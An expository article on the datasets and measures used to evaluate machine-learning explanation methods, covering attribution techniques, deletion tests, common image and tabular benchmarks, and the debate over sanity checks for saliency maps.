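# Benchmark datasets for evaluating explanation methods

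## What is tested when an explanation method is run on a dataset?

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, usually with one input, and returns an account of what the model's output depends on. The account may be a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph or a score for each field in a loan application. People want such accounts because a large model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read directly.

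Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, so researchers compare them, mostly on a small set of public datasets of digits, photographs, credit and census records, reviews, molecules and networks. There is much less agreement on how to evaluate explanations than on how to measure accuracy. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered no evidence beyond individual examples that looked convincing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected automatic measures of explanation quality from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

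### From dataset to score

In a typical test, researchers train a model f on part of a labeled dataset. They choose some inputs x, usually from the part they held back, and compute the outputs f(x). The explanation method takes f and x and returns an explanation. The researchers then use a measure to give each explanation a numerical score, and average the scores over many inputs.

An explanation describes the model, even though the dataset is used at nearly every step. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, for example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. It classified 94% of new posts correctly. The explanation for one post picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22%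 of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was therefore informative about the classifier, though absurd as an account of atheism, and it exposed a fault in the data that was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heatmap may come from a flaw in either the model or the explanation method, and that looking at the heatmap doesn't show which. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, since a bad method can make a bad model look sound.

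### The main families of method

Most of the methods tested are feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a column, a word, or an edge in a network) a score for its influence on one output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heatmap over its pixels.

Gradient methods score a feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. A common variant multiplies this rate by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show how this can fail in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In their example, a model has a single feature, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

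Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline value for each feature, the value that stands for the feature's absence (black, say, for a pixel). It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(b), a property with the name completeness.

LIME (Ribeiro et al.) explains a prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input by randomly removing words or masking image patches, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

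SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a calculation that starts from the model's average output and reveals the feature values one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change in expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, this equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

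Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, image models whose inner layers keep the spatial layout of the picture. It takes the grids of activity in the last such layer, weights each by its average gradient for the class in question, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper.

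A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model gives a different output, and it includes no scores. The standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), is an applicant whom a bank refused at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000.

Graph neural networks need their own explanation methods. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds. The network computes a node's output over several rounds, in each of which it updates every node by combining the node's current representation with messages from its neighbours. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) looks for a small subgraph, and a few features of its nodes, that carry as much information as possible about the network's prediction.

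These methods can disagree even when the model is fully known. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley averaging gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference between the two is somewhat subjective. The uniqueness proofs do not settle the choice either, because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof in favour of Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

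### Three yardsticks

Removal measures test an attribution against the model itself. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed disturbing the highest-scoring regions of an image first and watching how quickly the classifier's performance decays. The deletion test is the common form. Let z₁ be the input with its highest-scoring feature at the baseline value, z₂ the input with its two highest-scoring features there, and so on for n steps. Then, in the version that Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write down,

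D = (f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(zₙ)) / n

where f is the output for the class under explanation. A low D means that the output fell early, which counts in the attribution's favour. An insertion test runs the other way: it adds features to an empty or blurred input in order of score, and a high average is good.

Removing features also creates a new input that may be unusual. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, mention that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain background for a balloon. When an output falls, part of the fall may come from losing an important feature and part from the strangeness of what remains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, see no easy way to separate the two. Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing 15% of the pixels to limit this problem.

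Planted ground truth is a reason for the label that the dataset's makers built in, such as a house-shaped group of five nodes attached to a larger graph. An explanation scores well if it identifies the house. According to an online catalogue of evaluation measures maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, this test assumes that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended reason. If the model predicts the label from something else, a correct explanation of the model will fail the test.

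Some datasets compare explanations with marks made by people, such as a box around an object or a highlighted sentence in a review, rather than with a reason built into the data. In the "pointing game", an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an explanation that highlights the road is right about the classifier but counts as a miss.

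That objection depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which this literature often blurs. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what people think the reason should be. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human ratings of explanations or human labels, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn about user studies. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting would not show how the model works.

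Human annotation therefore measures plausibility. Removal measures are meant to test faithfulness, and planted ground truth tests it only if the model has learned the planted reason. None of them observes the model's workings directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

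### A worked example with two features

The model f = 2·x1 + x2 outputs 3 for the input (1, 1). With a baseline of 0 for both features, gradient times input gives the attribution (2, 1), and so does Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. The deletion test sets the features to their baseline one at a time and averages the resulting outputs to get D. Removing x1 first takes the output from 3 to 1 and then to 0, so D = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Removing x2 first takes it from 3 to 2 and then to 0, so D = (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The attribution ranks x1 above x2, and removing x1 first gives the lower D, so the test confirms the ranking.

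This agreement depends on the baseline. Suppose the two columns average 0.8 and 0.2 in the dataset, and the researcher removes a feature by replacing it with its mean. Removing x1 now lowers the output by 0.4 and removing x2 lowers it by 0.8, so deletion scores the opposite order higher. SHAP's linear formula also gives (0.4, 0.8). The model is the same, but the output of 3 is now compared with the average output of 1.8 instead of with 0.

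If x1 = x2 in every row, as if someone had copied a column, the models 3·x1 and 3·x2 predict exactly what f predicts on all the data. Their attributions at (1, 1) are (3, 0) and (0, 3). More generally, (2 + c)·x1 + (1 − c)·x2 fits equally well for any number c, with attribution (2 + c, 1 − c). These models all have the same held-out accuracy, and their attributions all satisfy completeness, since every pair adds up to 3. Each attribution is faithful to its own model, but the data can't be used to tell which one describes the model that training produced. An annotator who marked x1 as the real reason would pass the explanation of 3·x1 and wrongly fail the explanation of 3·x2.

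Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on several assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The copied column is a counterexample if "the same predictions" means predictions on the dataset.

Probing can still distinguish the models 3·x1 and 3·x2. If x1 is set to 0 and x2 stays at 1, the first model gives 0 and the second gives 3. But no row of the data resembles the probe input (0, 1). This does little harm with a linear model, but a deep network's output at such a point is an incidental result of training, and the deletion test still counts it.

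This problem arises in the definition of SHAP. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the model f = x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If "revealing" x2 includes using what it implies about x1, then at (1, 1) each feature gets an attribution of 1/4, although the model ignores x2. If the method instead averages over the unrevealed features as though they were independent of the revealed ones, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. Janzing and colleagues hold that only the second approach is right.

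Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between independent and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Independent averaging gave the index no credit, while conditional averaging gave it some because it correlates with columns such as waist circumference. They prefer independent averaging for a bank explaining its own scoring model and conditional averaging for a biologist looking for genes that matter. Independent averaging, however, evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

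*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes popular methods for assigning importance to suppressor variables, features that have no statistical link to the label but help a model cancel noise in another feature. A good linear model gives such a feature a nonzero weight, and a gradient method reports that weight. The explanation is faithful because the model does use the feature, but it misleads someone who wants to learn about the label.

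### What the dataset fixes in advance

Choosing a dataset fixes several of the quantities in this example, often without the researcher intending it. The most visible is the number of features. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran the same methods on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Across the three, LIME's insertion score (higher is better) fell from 0.81 to 0.41 to 0.34, and its deletion score (lower is better) fell from 0.39 to 0.22 to 0.05, so LIME appears to get steadily worse by one measure and better by the other. The survey attributes this to image size. The datasets also differ in other ways, but the raw scores clearly can't be compared across them. Size also limits which methods are practical. Exact Shapley averaging over a 100-by-100 image would involve 10,000 features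 in every possible order, whereas Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 calls to the model.

How often the copied-column problem arises depends on how redundant the features are. Exact copies are rare, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and waist circumference is correlated with body mass index. As features become more redundant, more models fit the data equally well, and removal tests produce inputs less like any in the dataset.

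Some data have a natural baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for image data and an all-zero vector for text, and advise checking that the model's output there is close to zero. A census table has no such obvious baseline. An age of zero describes a newborn, not a missing age, and the column mean depends on the dataset's composition, as the reversal from (2, 1) to (0.4, 0.8) showed.

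The ways to evaluate an explanation depend on whether anyone knows the reasons for the labels. Nobody knows them for most photographs and credit records, so only removal measures and human opinion are available.

The more test cases a dataset has, the smaller the difference between two methods a study can detect. If scores vary from input to input with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.04 for 25 inputs and 0.004 for 2,500. A dataset with only a few dozen annotated examples therefore cannot distinguish methods whose true averages differ by 0.02.

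Finally, datasets differ in how far models memorise them. The usual sign is the train–test gap, a model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. A large gap is likely when a dataset has few rows and many columns. Gevaert and colleagues observe that a model that has memorised its rows may rely on features that are uninformative outside the training data. A faithful explanation will then show chance patterns in that data. Memorisation also matters for privacy because an explanation may help an outsider work out whose records the model was trained on.

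## Which datasets do researchers use, and why these?

New explanation methods apply to images more often than to any other kind of data. Of the 312 methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 41% apply to images, 31% to text, 22% to tables, 13% to time series and 10% to graphs, and some apply to more than one. The papers came from twelve computer science conferences, including two on computer vision and one on language processing, so a wider search might have found a smaller share of methods for images and text.

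Privacy research uses a different mix of datasets. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of how explanations can leak information about the people in a training set. Its online companion table lists more than ten papers that use Adult (US census records), five that use Diabetes (hospital records), and four each for MNIST, CIFAR, FICO (applications for home-equity credit) and German Credit. Cora (research articles linked by citations), a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders, and the IMDB film reviews have one paper each. In total, tables account for at least 31 of about 50 uses, images for 15 (none from ImageNet) and text for one.

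The counts are small, and some entries share a source. One paper supplied both the Cora and Bitcoin entries, and another supplied four of the nine image datasets. Still, the contrast with Nauta's figures is large. Someone who combines a finding about how faithful explanations are with one about what information they leak will often be combining results from different kinds of data.

How researchers evaluate explanations also affects what they need from a dataset. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of papers relied on examples alone, 58% included measurements, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the subject. Of the 181 papers with measurements, 73 measured only one property, often plausibility. A dataset can serve for examples or an informal check of plausibility as long as readers can recognise a sensible explanation, which is easy with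 digits and photographs of animals.

The stock has changed little since those surveys:

- Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested defences against a privacy attack on Adult, a Taiwanese credit table, a hospital table and COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in Florida.
- Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, compared measures of explanation quality on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays.
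- Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, scored written explanations on six tables, including COMPAS and German Credit.
- Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to grade explanations of models trained on Breast Cancer, California Housing and a table of telephone customers.

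In these four papers, researchers with new questions still use old data such as German Credit, whose loans date from 1973 to 1975. Four papers are too few to tell how common each dataset is today.

### How large the datasets are

The rows for Adult and German Credit below follow the datasets' own pages, *Adult* (1996) and *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. The other sizes come from studies that used the data or from Nguyen's survey, which gives rounded figures. For most of the tables, the year is that of the data, and for the rest it is the year of publication.

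| Dataset | Items | Features or classes | Task | Year | Size as given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | | |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 28 × 28 grey pixels, 10 classes | Recognise a handwritten digit | 1998 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 32 × 32 colour pixels, 10 classes | Recognise an animal or vehicle | 2009 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| **Tables** | | | | | |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 features, 2 classes | Income above $50,000 | 1994 | UCI Machine Learning Repository |
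| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 features, 2 classes | Good or bad credit risk | 1973–75 | UCI Machine Learning Repository |
| FICO | Over 10,000 | 2 classes | Serious late payment | 2018 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Taiwan credit | 30,000 | 23 features, 2 classes | Default on payment | 2005 | Allana and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 53 features, 2 classes | Reoffending | 2013–14 | Allana and colleagues |
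| Hospital | 101,766 | 127 features, 2 classes | Readmission of a diabetic patient | 1999–2008 | Allana and colleagues |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 features, 2 classes | Malignant or benign tumour | 1995 | Fleischhauer and colleagues |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 8 features, numerical target | House value | 1990 | Fleischhauer and colleagues |
| **Text** | | | | | |
| IMDB | 50,000 | 2 classes | Positive or negative film review | 2011 | Nguyen and colleagues |
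| **Graphs** | | | | | |
| Cora | Over 2,000 | Words present in each abstract | Subject of a research article | 2008 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Bitcoin | 30,000 | Summaries of ratings, 2 classes | Trustworthiness of a trader | 2016 | Nguyen and colleagues |

Published sizes for the same dataset often disagree, partly because one name can cover different files. Nguyen and colleagues give Adult 24 features instead of 14, all binary, because they cut the numerical columns into ranges and turned categories into yes-or-no columns. A copy by Kohavi and Becker (2014), in *adult-census*, has 32,561 rows instead of 48,842. Allana and colleagues start from the full 48,842 and also end up with 32,561, after preprocessing that included removing missing values. But the 2014 copy has the same number of rows and still includes 2,399 incomplete ones, so the missing third of the data was probably lost by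 using only one of the two data files on the UCI page, not by cleaning.

German Credit has 20 features at UCI, but OpenML (2024), a dataset-sharing site, also has an extract with ten. Cedro and Martens list 11 features, which fits the extract if they counted the label. COMPAS originally has 7,214 rows, but it has 6,907 after Allana and colleagues preprocessed it and 6,172 in the version that Cedro and Martens used.

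The name "Diabetes" refers to three different datasets. The table in Nguyen's survey links to hospital records with over 100,000 rows, but the accompanying text describes short log entries from paper records and an automatic recorder. The Diabetes table in Cedro and Martens has 768 rows. Nguyen's survey also lists IMDB at 50,000 reviews in its table, but its description adds 8,765,568 reviews from Amazon. For Bitcoin, it gives 30,000 "items", which could mean traders or the ratings between them.

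Removing a random third of Adult's rows would result in a similar model, but dropping half the columns of German Credit changes what the model can depend on. An attribution can't assign importance to a column that isn't among the model's inputs, so two papers can both report results on German Credit while explaining models with different inputs.

### Why these datasets

Convenience is an obvious reason, though researchers rarely state it. Adult's page includes a few lines of Python that download the data. Barry Becker, who prepared the table, had already selected "reasonably clean records" of people over 16 with some income and some working hours. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has functions that load Breast Cancer and California Housing, and the SHAP package has one that loads Adult.

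Fleischhauer and colleagues worked in scikit-learn, and two of their three tables come with it. This is only circumstantial evidence that availability influenced their choice, since the third table doesn't come with the library, and they say they chose Breast Cancer for its moderate size, well-understood features and wide use in earlier research.

Allana and colleagues took four tables from previous work on privacy attacks that use explanations. They also copied much of the procedure of the attack they wanted to stop. They trained the model on 67% of each table, split the rest equally between training and testing the attack, and reduced each sensitive attribute to two values in the same way. Their models' accuracy matched published figures, at 84.58% on Adult, 75.07% on the Taiwanese credit table, 75.84% on COMPAS and 56.54% on the hospital table.

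A match of this kind shows only that a model resembles earlier ones, which may have been weak too. In the Taiwanese table, 23,364 of the 30,000 people did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be right about 77.9% of the time and would beat the neural network. The hospital table has equal numbers in its two classes, so 56.54% accuracy is only slightly better than a coin toss. A faithful explanation of either network therefore describes a model that has learned little of use for its task.

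Three of these four models trained in under a minute on an ordinary four-core processor, and the hospital model took about four minutes. These short training times made a large experiment practical. Allana and colleagues ran 352 attacks on the defended systems, covering combinations of defence, explanation method, table and sensitive attribute, and repeated each attack five times.

With images, computing time can rule out a dataset. Kiourti and colleagues studied robustness, meaning whether similar inputs get similar explanations. One of the measures they tested, Robustness-Sr, searches for the smallest change to a given set of features that makes the model misclassify the image. It finished within hours only after they reduced the number of samples. They could run it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on their one medical dataset, a set of chest X-rays. Each X-ray is a 224-by-224 colour image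 with 150,528 input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 784 for an MNIST digit. The full comparison of measures therefore exists only for the two datasets with smaller images.

Their own new measure did run on the X-rays. For each image, it trains a separate generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce realistic images. This network generates variants that the model scores much like the original, and the measure is how far the explanation shifts between them. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for an X-ray, so a thousand images would take about 13 hours for CIFAR-10 and 50 hours for X-rays.

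Limits on computing time can also change what a measure tests, even when its name stays the same. Kiourti and colleagues calculated fidelity by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether sets with higher total attributions caused larger falls in the output. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each set contained half the pixels. On the X-rays, they capped each set at 1,500 pixels, about 3% of the image, so that the calculation would finish in a reasonable time. These are very different tests, so their fidelity scores shouldn't be presented as if they measured the same thing.

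Some researchers choose datasets with features that a reader can judge. Cedro and Martens wanted tables with "semantically meaningful features" because they were studying explanations in sentences. In their example from German Credit, a 22-year-old who rents a home asks for €3,632 to buy a car. The amount counts against the applicant, while age and housing count in favour. Most people can follow that explanation, but nobody could write a similar one about the brightness of a single pixel. Allana and colleagues narrowed COMPAS from 53 features to ten by dropping identifiers, dates and mostly empty columns.

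Explanations may also look better on narrow tables. Fleischhauer and colleagues generated datasets with 20, 60 or 100 features and between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Their language-model grader rated explanations highest on the datasets with 20 features, while the number of rows made little consistent difference. The effect was modest, and the ratings come from a model, although they correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). Studies limited to tables with ten or twenty columns may therefore tend to overstate how understandable their explanations would be on wider data.

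Researchers choose some datasets because they come from domains that look high-stakes. Allana and colleagues point out that their four tabular datasets cover finance, medicine and justice. The datasets also had to contain private information, because the attack is meant to infer a person's sex, race or age from an explanation. MNIST has no such attribute. This probably explains much of the lead of tabular datasets in Nguyen's counts.

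A dataset's domain can sound more consequential than its prediction task. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone in the 1994 census earned over $50,000, which is not a decision about that person. The task in FICO is closer to a real decision. Its rows are anonymised applications from homeowners for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, and the label records whether the borrower fell 90 days behind at least once in two years. FICO is also unusual because its publisher released it for a competition on explainable machine learning.

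A dataset that included the correct explanation for each output would be an obvious choice, but Kiourti and colleagues note that such ground truth is often unavailable. Cedro and Martens ran into the same shortage with text. Standard measures of writing quality compare a generated passage with a reference, and reference explanations rarely exist.

Of the 361 papers in Nauta's review, including 49 that introduced no new method, 18 tested explanations on artificial data built so that the model should follow a known line of reasoning. About 60 compared explanations with what people who know the subject would expect, and 31 removed or added features step by step. Removing features requires no annotation beyond the labels, so it works on any labelled dataset, and researchers have little reason to leave the familiar ones. Graph research is a partial exception because its standard datasets have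 planted reasons, and later papers have reused the test procedure along with the data.

### Comparability and its price

The main argument for a shared set of datasets is that raw scores from different datasets can't be compared, as LIME's scores showed. If two papers test rival methods on the same data, any difference between their scores can't be due to the choice of dataset.

Familiar data also help with replication. Allana and colleagues reduced the attack's success by up to 49.47%. They ran the attack with and without each defence, so the comparison would have been valid on any table. Using familiar tables also lets researchers check that the undefended models behave like those in earlier work. Someone who repeats the experiment and gets 60% accuracy on Adult will know that something has gone wrong before looking at any explanations.

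This benefit depends on studies using the same data. If a paper says only "COMPAS", readers can't tell which rows and columns it used, and the published sizes show that these vary. Naming the exact file, columns and split takes a sentence or two. Allana and colleagues went further and published their code.

Wide use can also expose errors. Researchers had used Hofmann's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) for 25 years when the UCI Machine Learning Repository released a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), with a warning about severe coding errors in the original. An obscure table might never have received that scrutiny. But results on the corrected version can't be compared directly with those published on the old one, which gives researchers a reason to keep using data with known faults. In 2026, Cedro and Martens were still using a reduced version of German Credit with 11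 columns, compared with 21 in the corrected table.

The more serious complaint is that small datasets go with small models. Allana and colleagues used a network with two layers of 40 units for three of their four tables. Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade explanations of models such as logistic regression and random forests, which are far smaller than the grader. Success on small models is weak evidence that a method will work on a large language model, or even on a large image classifier. Defenders of shared datasets can reasonably reply that a method that fails on a small model is unlikely to do better on a big one. This makes the standard datasets more useful for rejecting methods than for recommending them.

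Some researchers combine familiar datasets with other data. Kiourti and colleagues added X-rays to MNIST and CIFAR-10, which exposed the limits of Robustness-Sr. Fleischhauer and colleagues added generated data to their three real tables, but in their main analysis only 484 of the 9,988 graded explanations concern real data. The average faithfulness rating was 4.25 out of 7 on the generated datasets and 3.84 on the real ones, so the overall average mostly reflects the higher ratings on generated data.

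## What can tests on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show?

An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit in the middle of a black square. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format for items of clothing. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs, whose backgrounds are rarely pure black, but the label usually names a single object near the centre. The empty background and the single central object explain much of what researchers have found with these datasets, including some results they first attributed to the explanation methods.

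### How a black background draws the digit

In MNIST, the background is black, which has the value 0. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so every background pixel gets a score of 0. The map can be nonzero only on the digit's strokes, and it will therefore look like the digit whatever the model has learned.

For example, a strip of four pixels might have the values (0, 1, 1, 0), with ink in the middle two. A linear model with weights (3, 2, −1, −4) gives the attribution (0, 2, −1, 0), and one with weights (−5, 1, 2, 6) gives (0, 1, 2, 0). The two models have very little in common, but both heatmaps highlight the two ink pixels.

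Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does the same. The method multiplies by the pixel value minus the baseline, which with a white baseline is 0 for the ink and −1 for the background. The attributions become (−3, 0, 0, 4) and (5, 0, 0, −6), so the ink gets no credit. On MNIST, the choice between black and white therefore decides whether nearly all the credit goes to the digit or to the space around it. Few pixels in a photograph are exactly black or exactly white, so most get some score with either baseline. The choice still matters for photographs, but it seldom leaves a whole object without credit.

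Empty pixels can be important to a model. An open-topped 4 differs from a 9 mainly by a gap, and a network that tells them apart may well rely on the gap being empty. Gradient times input gives the gap a score of zero. A deletion test with a black baseline can't detect this mistake, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

Shifting the pixel values exposes the same weakness. Suppose someone stores black as 1 and white as 2, and adjusts the model's constant term so that its outputs stay the same. For the model with weights (3, 2, −1, −4), gradient times input now gives (3, 4, −2, −4), so the background appears in the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST to show that transforming the input can manipulate explanations.

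### The sanity-check dispute

Saliency maps that resemble the object look convincing, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether they depend on the model at all. In their parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights were left. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

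In their label test, they shuffled the training labels of the two smaller datasets and trained new networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method produced much the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, its maps could not explain how images relate to their labels.

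Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it goes back through each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. This produces a crisp picture of the object, which stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. On MNIST, the picture still covered most of the digit after training on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, also failed.

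These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units in the surrounding 3-by-3 patch are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even random weights produce an outline.

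Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. On ImageNet, the shape of a bird remained visible in their explanations after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute scores reflected this resemblance. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A black background alone would produce this split. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, and two models have unrelated gradients on the rest, positive and negative equally often. The rank correlation between their gradient-times-input maps is then 0 with signs kept, but about 0.98 with absolute values, because both maps are zero at the black pixels.

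The input dominates a map that is multiplied by it, even for ImageNet photographs, which have few black pixels. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an ImageNet image by two different sets of random numbers, the products resembled each other. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the model's parameters. They also ran the checks on text, where the conclusions from images did not directly apply.

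### Whether the task is at fault

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the images could be responsible for these failures. An untrained network may already respond to the only object in view. If it does, correct saliency maps for the untrained and trained networks will both highlight the digit, so a match between them is not evidence against the method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually alone and near the centre.

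Their argument uses a causal diagram with four variables: the task T (a distribution of images and labels), the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the saliency map S. Arrows run from T to X and from T to M, since the task supplies the test images and the training data. Arrows also run from X to S and from M to S. This leaves a roundabout path between the model and the map, M ← T → X → S, which could create or hide an association that is not an effect of M on S. Yona and Greenfeld adjust for the task to block it:

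Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is an untrained model, and Λ(x) is the effect of training on the map for image x. Adebayo and colleagues considered only the natural task for each dataset, so their version of the sum has one term.

The diagram does not quite justify the word "confounding", which Yona and Greenfeld use for this problem. Both models in the test get the same image, and holding X fixed already blocks the path in the diagram as drawn. The formula makes better sense as an average over the different tasks a network could have learned for the same image. On that reading, the complaint is that Adebayo and colleagues tried too few tasks, and it holds without the causal analysis.

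Yona and Greenfeld added a second task by deleting the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and training a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. They treat this task and ordinary digit recognition as equally likely, so a whole digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, and the weights in the formula are 2/3 and 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the ordinary term is about zero, but the other term is not, because the map for the network trained to detect a missing half looks different from the map for an untrained network. Λ(x) is therefore not zero, and guided backpropagation passes.

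In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps for the untrained network differed from both.

For photographs they used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images. They joined pairs of photographs in random positions, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs was right about 77% of the time. In the printed example, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. The methods highlighted both photographs for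 a network with random weights and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet.

This evidence consists of example maps that readers judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Here, though, the reader only has to check whether the highlighting moves when the model changes, not whether a map looks sensible, because Yona and Greenfeld composed the images and knew which object determined the label. This check is hard to get wrong, but a handful of examples can't establish how often the highlighting moves.

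### What survives of the original claim

The broad claim of 2018, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, is false, because a method that did not depend on the model could not highlight one photograph for one network and two for another. An edge detector would still fail the test, since it gives the same map for every model, which makes every term of the formula zero. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to separate the existing methods, because both methods they tried meet it once the task is suitable.

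On ordinary digits and ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation produces much the same map for a trained network as for a random one. This is a practical problem even if both maps are correct, because someone debugging the classifier can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Yona and Greenfeld experiment with random weights but not with shuffled labels. Their objection also applies to the shuffled-label test. A network that has memorised shuffled labels for MNIST can still rely only on the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be a faithful explanation of the network.

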